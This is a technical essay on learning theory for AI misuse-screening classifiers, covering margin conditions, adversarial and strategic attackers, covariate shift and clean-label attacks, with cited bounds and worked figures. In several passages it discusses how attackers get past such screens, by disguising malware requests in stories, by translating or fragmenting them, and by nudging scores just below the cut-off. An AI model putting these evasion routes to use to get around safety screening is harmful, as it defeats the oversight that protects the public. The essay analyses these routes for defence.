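For every r below 0.5, η* crosses 1/2 at a steady slope, so the margin condition holds with α = 1. As r approaches 0.5, α stays at 1, but the slope flattens and the constant C grows without limit, as does Frank's upper bound on C, 16/(1 − 2r). At r = 0.5 the two classes coincide and every input is a tie, so the screen is no better than chance and the condition fails for every α above zero.

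Learning can stay fast even when the best achievable error is high. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) studied pairs of normal distributions in k dimensions. They found that the gap between a trained classifier's error under attack and the best achievable error shrinks as k/n, as long as the attack leaves some distance between the classes. At r = 0.45 in the table, a developer could therefore learn the best classifier quickly, but it would still err 48% of the time under attack.

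How much damage an attack does also depends on how the difference between the classes is spread over the features. Dan and colleagues compare two cases in which the classes are equally far apart. In the first, which includes screens that add up many weak cues, each of the k features differs by a little, and an attacker allowed to change every feature slightly can erase the whole difference. In the second, the same total difference is in a single feature, and the same attacker hardly affects it when k is large.

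The worked example seems to differ from misuse screening in two ways. First, harmless inputs move too, although harmless users do not try to get themselves blocked. If only harmful inputs move, the distance between the means shrinks by r instead of 2r. Each row of the table then corresponds to twice the listed radius, so the attacker needs r = 0.8 to make 68% of inputs ambiguous.

The other is that half of all inputs are harmful. But suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and a miss is 999 times as bad as a false block. The two classes then carry equal weight in the total cost, and the table applies unchanged if each input counts by the cost of getting it wrong. (Both adjustments are calculations that extend the published example.)

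### Training against attacks

Developers who expect such attacks often use adversarial training. For each training example, a search procedure looks for the permitted change that raises the training loss most, and training then adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss on the changed example. The training loss is usually cross-entropy, which is convex in the classifier's score. Without an attacker, near-minimal cross-entropy guarantees near-minimal error, but this guarantee can fail when an attacker can change the inputs.

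Frank's papers discuss a case in which harmful and harmless inputs are equally common and both are spread evenly over a ball of radius r, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. One possible classifier gives a tiny positive score everywhere except at the exact centre, where it gives a tiny negative score. The attacker can move any input onto the centre or keep it off the centre, whichever produces an error, so the error under attack is 100%. But all the scores are almost zero, and in this example a score of zero has the lowest possible cross-entropy. The training loss can therefore be arbitrarily close to its minimum while the classifier is wrong on every attacked input.

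No convex loss avoids this problem for every distribution. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) gives a similar negative result for convex worst-case losses when the developer chooses from a restricted set of classifiers.

For data with a density, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), also by Frank, shows that the guarantee returns exactly when the classifier with the lowest attacked error is essentially unique, meaning that any two such classifiers differ only in ways that do not affect the attacked error. The classifier is unique in this sense exactly when some optimal attack produces no ties at η* = 1/2. This no-ties requirement is the mildest kind of margin condition, and it again applies after the attack.

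The 2025 paper turns this into numbers. If every η* is at least some distance g from 1/2, then the excess attacked error is at most a constant times the excess training loss. The constant is about 2.6 times the one in the corresponding bound without an attacker, so the attack adds little if g stays the same. But g usually shrinks, and for cross-entropy the constant grows roughly as 1/g². It is about 20 when g is 1/4 and about 13,000 when g is 0.01. (The two values for cross-entropy are a calculation from Frank's formula.)

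Frank's most general bound requires only that there are no ties, and it uses the share of inputs with η* within t of 1/2 for every t. If that share is proportional to t, as in the normal example, the bound for cross-entropy shrinks roughly as the fourth root of the excess training loss. Ignoring constants, an excess loss of 0.0001 then allows an excess error of 0.1, compared with 0.002 without an attacker. With constants included, the bound exceeds 1 at that loss and so guarantees nothing. She does not know whether the bound is the best possible.

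For some losses, such as the ρ-margin loss, the guarantee holds for every data distribution. The ρ-margin loss is 1 for a wrong answer, falls linearly to 0 as the score moves to a distance ρ on the correct side, and stays at 0 beyond that. With this loss, the excess error under attack never exceeds the excess training loss. However, the loss isn't convex, so training may fail to get near its minimum.

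### Inputs close to a change of verdict

A developer can learn little from Frank's results about how many labels they need. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, answer that question for classifiers that estimate η, starting from a fact that holds for every classifier and every distribution.

Let E be a classifier's ordinary excess risk. Let B be the share of inputs that have both verdicts within distance r, so that a permitted change can flip the answer. Let E_r be the attacked error minus the ordinary Bayes risk. Then

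(E + B)/2 ≤ E_r ≤ E + B.

The proof looks at one input x at a time. If the classifier gives the same verdict everywhere within r of x, the attacker can do nothing, and x contributes only its ordinary excess risk. If both verdicts occur within r, the attacker can always produce an error, whichever label x has. The error is then 1, where the Bayes classifier would have had 1/2 − |η(x) − 1/2|. The difference is

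1/2 + |η(x) − 1/2|,

which is between 1/2 and 1. In this case x adds 1 to the count for B and at most |2η(x) − 1| to E, so the difference is at least half of their sum and no more than the whole. Averaging over all inputs gives the result.

Without an attacker, errors on ambiguous inputs add little to the excess risk, and fast learning depends on this. Under attack, if an input is close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to change the verdict, the classifier errs on it with probability at least 1/2, and this probability is highest when the label is clear. In the invented table of requests, it would be 0.6 for an exploit request with a harm probability of 0.4, and 0.99 for a ransomware request with a harm probability of 0.99. The margin condition limits only the number of ambiguous inputs, while B counts ambiguous and clear inputs equally.

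In an example from Frank's 2024 paper, no input is ambiguous, so the Bayes risk is zero. Inputs lie between −1 and 1. Those between −1/4 and 1/4, about 10% of the total, are harmful, and the rest are harmless. With r = 0.1, however, the best classifier still has an attacked error of 8%. Once r reaches 1/8, no classifier can do better than allowing everything, which gives an error of 10%, because blocking a region around the harmful interval would cause at least as many errors at the region's edges as it prevented.

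### How the attack enters the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues turn this choice between keeping a small region and giving it up into a rate. They assume that inputs fill a k-dimensional cube without very dense or very empty parts, that η has smoothness β, and that the margin condition holds with exponent α on the clean data. Up to constants, the best guarantee for E_r is then

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+k)) + ψ(r).

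The first term is Audibert and Tsybakov's rate for clean data. The second is the price of the attack:

- ψ(r) = r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ < 1
- ψ(r) = r if αβ > 1

At αβ = 1 the price is also r, with an extra logarithmic factor if β is above 1.

The first formula can be explained by supposing that η fluctuates around 1/2, forming small islands of width h where the best decision differs from that of the surroundings. Because η is smooth, it can move away from 1/2 by only about h^β on an island. A classifier that ignores the island makes the wrong decision there, which adds about h^β·h to the error. A classifier that makes the right decision there has to change its decision at the island's edges, where the attacker can exploit a strip of width r, adding about r to the error. These two errors are equal when h is about r^(1/(β+1)). The margin condition limits the number of such islands to about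 h^(αβ−1), and multiplying that number by r gives ψ(r).

When αβ is above 1, many small islands would violate the margin condition. The attack can still add error along a single ordinary boundary, where the share of inputs within reach is proportional to r. A larger α cannot remove this boundary as long as some inputs should pass and others should not. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, leaving out constants, raising α from 1/2 to 1 lowers the added error from about 0.03 to 0.01. In smoother problems, where α can be larger relative to 1/β, the added error stays at order r.

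ψ(r) does not depend on the number of labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the worst distribution in their class, it would remain even if a developer knew η exactly. This is because they compare risk under attack with the ordinary Bayes risk, which no classifier can reach under attack. In the normal example, this unavoidable part is the rise from 31% to 46% at r = 0.4. Dan and colleagues found a fast rate because they compared each classifier with the best one under attack, which leaves this part out.

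More labels therefore make the attack relatively more important. With k = 10, β = 1, α = 1/2 and a million labels, the two terms are equal at r = 0.1. Below that radius, the developer's lack of data does more harm than the attacker. More labels make this radius smaller. If η is smoother in some directions than in others, the order of the attack term depends only on the roughest direction.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) study adversarially trained neural networks in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*. Their bound for classification contains an attack term proportional to r and a statistical term of order n^(−β/(2k+3β)), where β is the smoothness of the function the network must learn. With k = 10, β = 2 and a million labels, the statistical term is about 0.35, ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bound requires every harm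 probability to stay a fixed distance from 1/2, which is impossible if η passes continuously from one side of 1/2 to the other.

The margin condition on clean data still speeds up one step. Suppose a developer has N finished classifiers, simulates the attack on held-out labelled examples, and picks the classifier with the fewest errors. Zhang and colleagues show that its expected E_r is at most twice that of the best candidate plus a term of order

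(log N / n)^((1+α)/(2+α)),

where n is now the number of held-out examples. This is the same exponent as in the ordinary fast rate. Choosing among candidates can thus remain cheap, although the best candidate still pays for the attack. The simulation also has to find the worst permitted change for each example, which is far harder for text than for a few numbers.

### Trading accuracy for robustness

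A classifier tuned for clean data keeps small islands of one class inside another whenever the data support them, but removing many of these islands works better against an attacker. Zhang and colleagues study this conflict by capping the ordinary excess risk and finding how low E_r can be under that cap.

In their example, k = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2). The best rate under attack is n^(−3/8). If the developer also requires the best rate for clean data, which is n^(−1/2), the rate under attack worsens to n^(−1/3). With a million labels, and ignoring constants, E_r rises from 0.0056 to 0.01. This gap is modest, and the ratio between the two rates under attack grows only as n^(1/24), but no method can close the gap for all distributions in the class.

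Some distributions avoid the trade-off. In the normal example, the cut-off of 0.5 is best with or without an attacker, for r up to 0.5. Frank also gives conditions in one dimension under which the boundaries of the best classifiers with and without an attacker lie within r of each other, which can limit the loss of ordinary accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with 400 training examples and chose the amount of smoothing using either clean or attacked held-out data. At larger attack radii, choosing it on clean data left many more inputs near a change of verdict, while choosing it on attacked data reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. They also tested their method on 569 breast tumours described by three measurements. Averaged over 17 attack radii, its error was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% and 7.0% for two methods of adversarial training. These problems are small and have few features,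 unlike a language model's input.

### An attacker who cannot test the screen

The margin condition is much more useful when the attacker cannot respond to the finished classifier, as the attackers discussed so far could. *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2020) studies classifiers that label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. In its main model, inputs move by a distance r in a random direction. The paper also considers an attacker who knows η and moves each input to the point within r where η is lowest, if η was above 1/2 at the original input, or highest otherwise. This attacker has no access to the training sample, and his moves do not depend on the classifier trained from it.

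For random moves and β up to 1, the best rate is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+k)) or r^(β(1+α)), whichever is larger.

Zhang and colleagues give the same rate for the attack based on η. The second term comes from the plug-in classifier argument, with the estimation error replaced by the largest change in η that a move of length r can cause, about r^β. For β = 1 and r = 0.01, the two kinds of attack have the following effects, again omitting constants.

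| α | Attacker responds to the classifier | Attacker's moves fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

In a smoother setting with α = 1, Xing and colleagues find that random and aimed moves both increase error by an amount proportional to r². Their formulas imply that the increase is about 2k times as large for aimed moves in k dimensions. They also find that adding random noise to the training data does not help when the moves are small.

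This attacker neither sees the classifier nor acts on the true label. He moves two inputs at the same x in the same way, even if one is harmful and the other harmless. A person who asks for an exploit knows what it is for, so the worst-case model is closer to misuse in this respect. The fixed attack resembles someone who makes a request look as innocent as possible and has a single try. Someone who can send variations and see which ones the screen blocks is closer to the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' model.

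### How well the model fits text

To apply these results to requests, a developer has to define the distance between two requests. One option is to count the changed words. But the model assumes that a small change to a request never changes its true label. With r = 3 words, it would therefore count an error against a classifier that correctly tells the two disk-wiping requests apart.

A rewrite can also change most of a request's text without changing its purpose, for example by translating it or scattering it in fragments through a codebase. Embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts, may be close together for some paraphrases, but nothing guarantees this for rewrites designed to fool a model. A bounded attack describes typos, swapped characters and exchanged synonyms reasonably well, but not an attacker who rewrites the whole request around a different story.

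The rates transfer to text even less well than the model does. The smallest possible change to a text is one character or token, so formulas for what happens as r shrinks to zero are of little use. Zhang and colleagues also assume that inputs fill a cube fairly evenly. With 1,000 dimensions, β = 1, α = 1/2 and a million labels, their statistical term is 0.98 before constants.

The inequality between E_r and E + B survives, however, because its proof uses no geometry. It needs only a set of permitted replacements for each input that includes the input itself, and labels that stay the same. One can replace the ball of radius r with all the rewrites that keep a sender's purpose and that the sender could find. B then becomes the share of requests for which some of these rewrites pass and others don't. (This extension is an observation about the proof. Zhang and colleagues leave rates for more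 general sets of changes to future work.)

The same reasoning applies when only harmful senders rewrite. If the screen allows x, they gain nothing by rewriting it, and the error on x is the ordinary one. If the screen blocks x but would allow some rewrite of it, harmful senders submit the rewrite and get through, while harmless senders submit x and get blocked. The screen is then wrong about everyone who starts from x, whatever the value of η(x).

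## Attackers who can send any input

Someone who wants help with malware can rewrite the whole request, so no attack radius limits the inputs the classifier may receive. A short argument seems to show that the margin condition must fail if attackers can send any input.

### Requests chosen to be ambiguous

Suppose attackers find requests whose harm probability is exactly c and send only those. If these requests make up any positive share π of the traffic, at least π of all requests lie within t of the threshold, however small t is. For every α above zero, C·t^α shrinks to zero along with t, so the condition can hold only with α = 0.

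Some versions of the condition, including Audibert and Tsybakov's, exclude inputs exactly at the threshold. Attackers can avoid this exclusion by sending inputs slightly to one side. If 1% of requests lie 0.0001 from the threshold, the condition can still hold with α = 1, but C must be at least 100.

The argument does not apply to the Massart condition, which leaves no inputs near the threshold for attackers to send. Tsybakov's condition with a finite α allows ambiguous requests as long as they are rare, but attackers can send them often.

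However, attackers have less control over η than the argument assumes, because η depends on who sends a text. Attackers who send an ambiguous text in large numbers make it less ambiguous. To hold it at c, they have to copy requests that harmless people also send, and in the right proportion. At c = 1/2 this takes one attacker for every harmless sender. At c = 0.001 it takes one for every 999, so attackers who sent only 0.1% of the traffic could make all of it ambiguous by imitating the harmless mix perfectly. (These proportions follow from the definition of η.)

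Perfectly imitating a legitimate user rarely helps an attacker, because a person who wants ransomware gains nothing from asking how to debug a web form. Imitation is a more realistic worry for dual-use requests, where attackers want the same help as professionals.

### Why the damaging requests are clear ones

Attackers who send ambiguous requests break the margin condition but add little to excess risk, because either decision on a tie has the same expected loss. They do raise the Bayes risk, because even the best classifier gets half of the ties wrong when both errors are weighted equally.

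If an attack makes up 1% of the traffic and every request in it is an exact tie, it adds about 0.5 percentage points to the Bayes risk and nothing directly to the excess risk, while α falls to zero. An attack of the same size adds one percentage point to the excess risk if its requests are all plainly harmful (η = 1) but disguised well enough that the screen allows them. In that case the exponent α stays the same, and the share of ambiguous requests falls slightly because the attack adds only clear ones.

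An attacker who wants a harmful reply would choose the disguised requests. A developer who measured α before and after such an attack would see no sign of it.

The fast-rate theorem does not rule out this outcome, because it applies only if training examples and future requests come from the same distribution. If correctly labelled disguised requests made up 1% of a large training sample, a good set of candidate classifiers would include one that catches them, and training would favour it. A screen that misses them all was therefore probably trained on few or none.

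### A few attackers in a large stream

Suppose now that the training sample contains the attackers' requests in the same proportion as future traffic. Suppose also that attackers have made a share π of the traffic ambiguous, and that the rest satisfies the Massart condition with |2η − 1| ≥ h. The calculation in this subsection extends the argument for fast rates and does not come from a paper.

A classifier with excess risk ε can disagree with the Bayes classifier on all the ambiguous requests, and on a share of at most ε/h of clear ones. The total disagreement D is therefore at most π + ε/h. Putting this into the earlier bound ε ≤ √(d·D/n) and solving gives, up to constants,

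ε ≤ √(π·d/n) + d/(h·n).

With d = 100, a million labels, h close to 1 and π = 0.001, the first term is about 0.0003 and the second is 0.0001. The attackers therefore raise the bound from 0.0001 to about 0.0004. The margin condition has technically failed, since α is now zero, but most of its benefit remains because the bound is still far below the slow rate of 0.01.

The extra term can arise in two ways. Random labels on ambiguous requests can lead training to choose a candidate classifier that makes mistakes on clear requests. Training can also pick the worse decision on the attackers' own requests. Attackers can't cause this second kind of error with requests whose harm probability is exactly 1/2, because both decisions are then equally good. They add the most excess error with a harm probability just far enough from 1/2 to matter, but too close for the available labels to show which decision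 is better. With 1,000 attack requests in the sample and d = 100, that probability is around 0.34 or 0.66.

An average over all traffic is a poor measure of security. If attackers send 0.1% of requests, a screen that lets all of those requests through has an average error only 0.001 higher than an otherwise identical screen that blocks them. Doubling the harmless traffic would roughly halve that difference without blocking any more attacks. Counting a miss as 999 false blocks makes the difference much larger, but the average loss still falls as attackers become rarer, even if a single successful attack does as much harm as before.

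### Guarantees for separate groups of requests

A developer could instead ask for a guarantee on the attackers' requests alone. In multi-group learning, a single classifier must perform well on each of many overlapping groups of inputs, compared with the best candidate for that group. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) shows that each group can have its own rate.

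If a group g contains a share P(g) of all inputs, about n·P(g) training examples come from it. Let L be the logarithm of the number of candidate-group pairs. Up to constants and smaller terms, the excess risk within the group is at most √(L/(n·P(g))) in general, and at most L/(n·P(g)) if the group satisfies a Bernstein condition. A group satisfies this condition if it satisfies the Massart condition and some candidate agrees with the Bayes classifier throughout the group. Tsybakov-type conditions give rates between these two. The developer doesn't need to know which groups qualify, and the general bound still applies to those that don't.

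The method assigns a weight to each pair of a candidate classifier and a group, and uses each pair only on inputs from that group. It goes through the training examples in order and shifts weight towards pairs that have predicted well. For a new input, it takes the pairs for that input's groups, averages their weights over the whole run, and picks one pair at random according to those averages. This takes less data than training a separate classifier for every combination of groups. Twenty overlapping groups can divide the inputs into more than a million regions, but the data the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

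The table takes L = d = 100 and a million labels, and again omits constants.

| Attackers' share of traffic | Attack examples in training | Average excess risk, all traffic | Excess risk on attacks, slow rate | Excess risk on attacks, fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.0002 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
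| 10% | 100,000 | 0.0033 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

As attackers become rarer, the average excess risk falls but the guarantee against them weakens. When attacks make up 0.1% of inputs, an average excess risk of 0.0004 still allows an excess risk of about 0.3 on the attacks. With the paper's constants included, even the fast bound in the 0.1% row exceeds 1.

A margin condition still helps within a group, since clear attacks are easier to learn than ambiguous ones. But Sun and colleagues prove that when one candidate beats the others by a fixed amount only on average over a group, every method can still be limited to the slow rate. The fast rate requires that advantage within every set of inputs that belong to exactly the same groups. If one group is "mentions malware" and another is "written in French", the best candidate for malware requests must lead both on those in French and on those in other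 languages.

The groups are also sets of inputs, such as requests that contain encoded text. Requests from attackers can be a group only if the classifier's input identifies the sender. Requests that use a disguise nobody had used when the developer collected the data form a group with P(g) = 0, for which the bounds are infinite.

### Training on one kind of traffic and facing another

The theory of covariate shift covers cases between plentiful training data and none. It assumes that the distribution of inputs changes between training and use while η stays the same. In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) worked out how much labels from a source distribution P help with a target distribution Q. Here P would be the developer's training data and Q the requests attackers send.

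Their transfer exponent γ measures how thinly P covers the places where Q puts its inputs. For a typical target input x and every radius r, measured as a fraction of the largest possible distance, it requires

P(inputs within r of x) ≥ C′ · r^γ · Q(inputs within r of x)

for some constant C′ > 0. If γ = 0, training data are never scarcer around an attack than the attacks themselves by more than a constant factor. A larger γ means that training data become relatively scarcer the closer one looks. The exponent has a direction: a broad training set can help with a narrow kind of attack even when data on that attack would say little about the broad set.

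Suppose Q spreads its inputs fairly evenly over k dimensions and satisfies the margin condition with exponent α, and η has smoothness β of at most 1. With n_P labels from the source and n_Q from the target, the best possible excess risk on the target is of order

( n_P^((2β+k)/(2β+k+γ)) + n_Q )^(−β(1+α)/(2β+k)).

The outer exponent comes from Audibert and Tsybakov's rate for plug-in classifiers. The expression in brackets is an effective number of labels. For k = 2 and β = 1, a million source labels are worth about as much as a million target labels if γ = 0, 10,000 if γ = 2, and 1,000 if γ = 4. With α = 1 and no target labels, the excess risk is of order 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03 respectively. At γ = 2, 10,000 labelled attacks from a red team would contribute as much as the million source labels.

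The margin condition in this formula applies to the attack traffic Q, so a favourable α on the training data does not help. A larger α on Q speeds up learning at every finite γ. But if attackers send requests from a region where P has no mass, γ is infinite and all the source labels together count as one label, whatever the value of α. The training data then do not limit the classifier's errors in that region, even when every request there is plainly harmful. Kpotufe and Martinet prove their lower bound for learners that know both the source and target input distributions, so in the worst case even an unlimited log of unlabelled attacks would not improve the rate.

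Two of their assumptions favour the developer. The first is that Q does not depend on the classifier, but an attacker can search for inputs that the finished screen misses. The second is that each input's harm probability, η, stays fixed, but η rises for a harmless-looking text when attackers start using it.

Developers can label the attacks they find and retrain. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (Liang, 2022) studies whether attacks make good training data. It uses a model whose initial inputs cover only some directions of the input space, so training on them reveals nothing about the others. The inputs then move step by step in the direction that most increases the current model's loss, while the best possible model stays the same. When the task is to predict a number, the inputs move towards those that are most useful for training the next model, but in classification they move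 towards those that are hardest to learn from. The result concerns an idealised linear model and attackers who follow the slope of its loss, but it is a reason not to assume that each round of attacks will supply the training data the classifier lacks.

### Attackers who stop once they pass

Rewriting a request takes effort, and a rewrite may also make the reply less useful. Strategic classification models people who change their inputs at a cost to get a favourable decision. In the version used by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, a person gains u from passing and chooses the new input x′ that maximises

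u · (1 if x′ passes, otherwise 0) − cost(x, x′).

People whose input already passes leave it unchanged. Others change their input only if some passing version takes less effort than u to reach, and they choose the version that takes the least, since more effort would bring no further gain.

The model therefore predicts bunching just past the cut-off. Suppose a screen blocks scores of 0.5 or more, and each attacker can afford to lower the score by up to 0.2. Attackers with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 move to just below 0.5, and those above 0.7 give up. The scores then show a gap above the cut-off and a pile immediately below it. (The prediction and the example are inferences from the model; records of deployed systems can show whether real attackers behave this way.)

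The requests that collect near the boundary have borderline scores, but they need not be ambiguous. If mostly attackers change their requests to land there, most of these requests are harmful, and the screen misclassifies requests with a high η. A margin condition on the original traffic does not limit how many requests collect there.

A developer who knows how much effort it takes to change a request can compensate. In the example, lowering the cut-off to 0.3 stops everyone who started above 0.5. People who started between 0.3 and 0.5 can still pass by changing their requests, but harmless users in that range have to change theirs too. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that when the effort depends on how far the input is moved, anticipating people's responses can completely cancel the effect of gaming on accuracy.

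Small errors about the costs can undo this. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider any two cost functions of their type that weight the features even slightly differently. They prove that there are data on which each has a perfect linear classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one is no better than chance under the other. This is a worst case, with data chosen to fit the developer's mistake. They propose training against the most damaging cost function in a set of plausible ones. Their bound on the gap between training loss and error after people game the classifier shrinks as 1/√n and uses no margin condition. For text, even the plausible set is hard to specify, because a language model can produce hundreds of rewrites for very little money. If rewriting costs nothing, everyone who can find a version that passes will use it.

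Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, use the term "induced risk" for a model's error on the distribution that its own deployment creates. This causes a further problem for fast rates. The usual argument compares classifiers on the same examples. If people respond to the classifier, each candidate faces different inputs, so one sample no longer supports the comparison. Each candidate's induced distribution may also have its own α. (This consequence for the margin condition is an inference from their definition.)

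Chen and colleagues also distinguish changes that alter the true label from changes that don't. In their example, a loan applicant sees that a model penalises debt more than it rewards savings, and uses $20,000 of savings to pay off half of a $40,000 debt. This may make the applicant a better credit risk. Likewise, a user who removes a request for working malware and keeps a general question about security has made the request less harmful. A user who hides the same malware request in a story has changed only the input. A screen that treated these two changes alike would either block the general question or allow the disguised request.

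### Requests chosen one at a time

An attacker can also choose each request after seeing how the screen handled the last one. The inputs may then have no fixed distribution. The fast rates require one, and without it the "share of inputs" in the margin condition has no clear meaning.

Suppose the correct label depends only on whether a single number between 0 and 1 is above a cut-off. With random data this is among the easiest problems to learn, because new inputs rarely land in the shrinking range where the correct label is still unknown. An attacker, however, can send the midpoint of that range every time. Whichever answer the screen gives, some cut-off that fits all the earlier labels makes it wrong. So for any deterministic screen, there is a true cut-off and a sequence of inputs on which it errs in every round, even though the labels contain no noise.

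*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with two measures of complexity. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from random data. Limiting mistakes on every sequence an attacker could choose requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of rounds for which an attacker can keep both answers possible, whatever the earlier labels were. For cut-offs on the real line, the VC dimension is 1 and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If only a million cut-offs are possible, the attacker can force about 20 mistakes, because each mistake halves the number of cut-offs that remain.

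When labels are noisy, regret replaces the count of mistakes. It is the number of errors the screen makes over T rounds minus the number made by the best single candidate in hindsight. A count of ambiguous rounds can then take over the role of the margin condition. (The following derivation combines a published regret bound with the argument for fast rates, and does not itself come from a paper.)

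Sun and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts the weights on a finite number of candidates after every round. Let L now be the logarithm of the number of candidates. Against any sequence, and ignoring constants and a very small factor, its regret relative to a candidate is at most √(L·V) + L, where V adds up the squared differences between the algorithm's loss and that candidate's loss in each round. Suppose attackers choose the inputs but each label follows its true harm probability, and take the Bayes classifier as the candidate for comparison. Let N(t) be the expected number of rounds in which η is within t of 1/2. These rounds add at most N(t) to V. In all other rounds, the expected squared difference is at most 1/(2t) times the expected difference, so together they add at most R/(2t), where R is the expected regret. Solving for R gives, up to constants,

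R ≤ √(L·N(t)) + L/t.

With L = 100, a million rounds, 1,000 ambiguous requests and no noise elsewhere, the regret is a few hundred errors. The general bound, √(L·T), allows 10,000. Attackers can therefore choose the order and content of every request without removing the benefit of clear labels, as long as few rounds are ambiguous. If they can make every round ambiguous, the bound returns to the slower √(L·T) rate.

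Regret, like average risk, can be low even when the screen misses many of the attacks that matter, because those misses may be only a few hundred errors among a million requests. Regret also compares the screen only with its own candidates, so if none of them can recognise a disguise, the screen can let through every request that uses it without adding to its regret.

Selective sampling concerns how many labels a screen needs to request as it runs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) reports a bound by Huang and colleagues for random inputs under Tsybakov noise. The expected number of excess errors stays constant as the number of rounds T grows, while label requests grow as d·T^(2/(2+α)), up to logarithms. With α = 1, a screen that applies a cut-off to one number would need about 10,000 labels in a million rounds, before constants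 and logarithms. With α = 0, it may need to request a label in every round. The saving in labels depends on ambiguous inputs being rare, which attackers who choose the input sequence can prevent.

### Correct labels on chosen inputs

Some attackers can choose inputs but cannot falsify labels. In a model that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2023, a stream mixes random inputs with any number of injected ones, and every input gets its correct label. The screen gets no information about which inputs attackers injected.

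If the screen may abstain, and abstaining on injected inputs carries no penalty, a finite VC dimension d is again enough. When labels are noise-free and the distribution of clean inputs is known, Blanchard and colleagues limit mistakes over T rounds to order d·log T, with at most two expected abstentions on clean inputs. For a cut-off on one number, their bound is 48 mistakes in a million rounds, however many inputs attackers inject. If the clean distribution is unknown and the attackers fix their inputs in advance, no method can keep both mistakes and clean abstentions well below √(d·T) for the hardest sets of candidates. With d = 1 and a million rounds, that is 1,000.

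Adding correctly labelled attacks to the training data can harm a classifier even when the developer trains it only once. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) considers an attacker who inspects a clean random sample and adds points with their true labels. It shows that these additions can make every known optimal algorithm for binary classification perform suboptimally on new inputs from the clean distribution. Algorithms based on uniform convergence, meaning that training error is close to true error for all candidate classifiers at once, keep their guarantees, so these simpler methods may be safer for a developer who mixes correctly labelled red-team examples with ordinary traffic.

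Label noise makes the problem harder. Heinzler extends the definition of clean-label attacks to random labels, so that an attacker chooses an input and its label is then drawn according to the true η. This definition covers Tsybakov noise, but her theorem assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. A remark extends the theorem to the Massart condition. The theorem also assumes a known distribution of clean inputs and a single cut-off on one number.

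Her algorithm abstains wherever the remaining cut-offs disagree. It divides this region into three parts that are equally likely under the clean distribution and waits until M labelled inputs have fallen in the middle part. It then discards the cut-offs that made many more errors on those inputs than the best cut-off did. With high probability, each step shrinks the region by at least a third. Injected inputs in the middle part only speed this up, because their labels are as informative as any others. The expected number of excess errors is at most 1 over the whole run.

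The price depends on the noise. If a share ν of labels is wrong, the algorithm uses M = 16·log T/(1 − 2ν)². For a million rounds, this is about 880 labels per step when a quarter of labels are wrong, 22,000 at 45%, and 550,000 at 49%. The bound on expected abstentions is about 60,000 at a quarter and 540,000 at 45%. (The figures are calculated from her formulas.)

Under Tsybakov's condition, no fixed ν below 1/2 bounds the label noise on every input. Ambiguous inputs may be rare in clean traffic, but an attacker can fill the middle part with them, so that M labels reveal almost nothing about where the cut-off lies. Heinzler lists this case as an open problem. Tsybakov's condition guarantees only that most labels on randomly drawn inputs are informative, whereas Massart's guarantees this for every input, including those an attacker chooses.

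Clean-label models also assume that the screen receives the correct label, at least whenever it makes a prediction. In practice, a person or a stronger model may review a request that a misuse screen blocks or escalates, but a disguised request that passes usually gets no label. The developer can review a random sample of allowed requests, but if one in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 100,000 will contain only about ten attacks.

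## Measurements of how ambiguous harm labels are

Much of the theory depends on how many requests have a harm probability η near the threshold c, but nobody can observe η directly. One can argue plausibly that η is usually far from c or that it is often close. Several research groups have measured it indirectly by asking many people to label the same texts.

### When a written policy settles the label

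A policy on a narrow category of harm can leave little room for disagreement about labels. If the policy forbids synthesis instructions for nerve agents, a careful reader can tell for nearly every request whether it asks for them.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested how much a detailed policy makes labels more consistent. They produced documents defining harassment (in more than 300 lines), hate speech and non-violent crime, with rulings on borderline cases. Six language models labelled real ChatGPT conversations, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full document. With the paragraph, models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the model and the category. The strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000 when given the full document, and the largest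 reduction was 57-fold.

Part of this improvement came from deciding what counts as harmful. For example, the paragraph definitions included dual-use security questions, while the full document excludes them. Excluding them brings the probability of a "harmful" label close to 0, but attackers can still send these questions. A developer can therefore make the margin condition hold by writing more precise rules, but any harm from the excluded requests no longer counts as error. Whether η is far from c depends on whether "truly harmful" means that the request breaks the policy or that the sender will do harm with the answer.

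### When the text does not show who is asking

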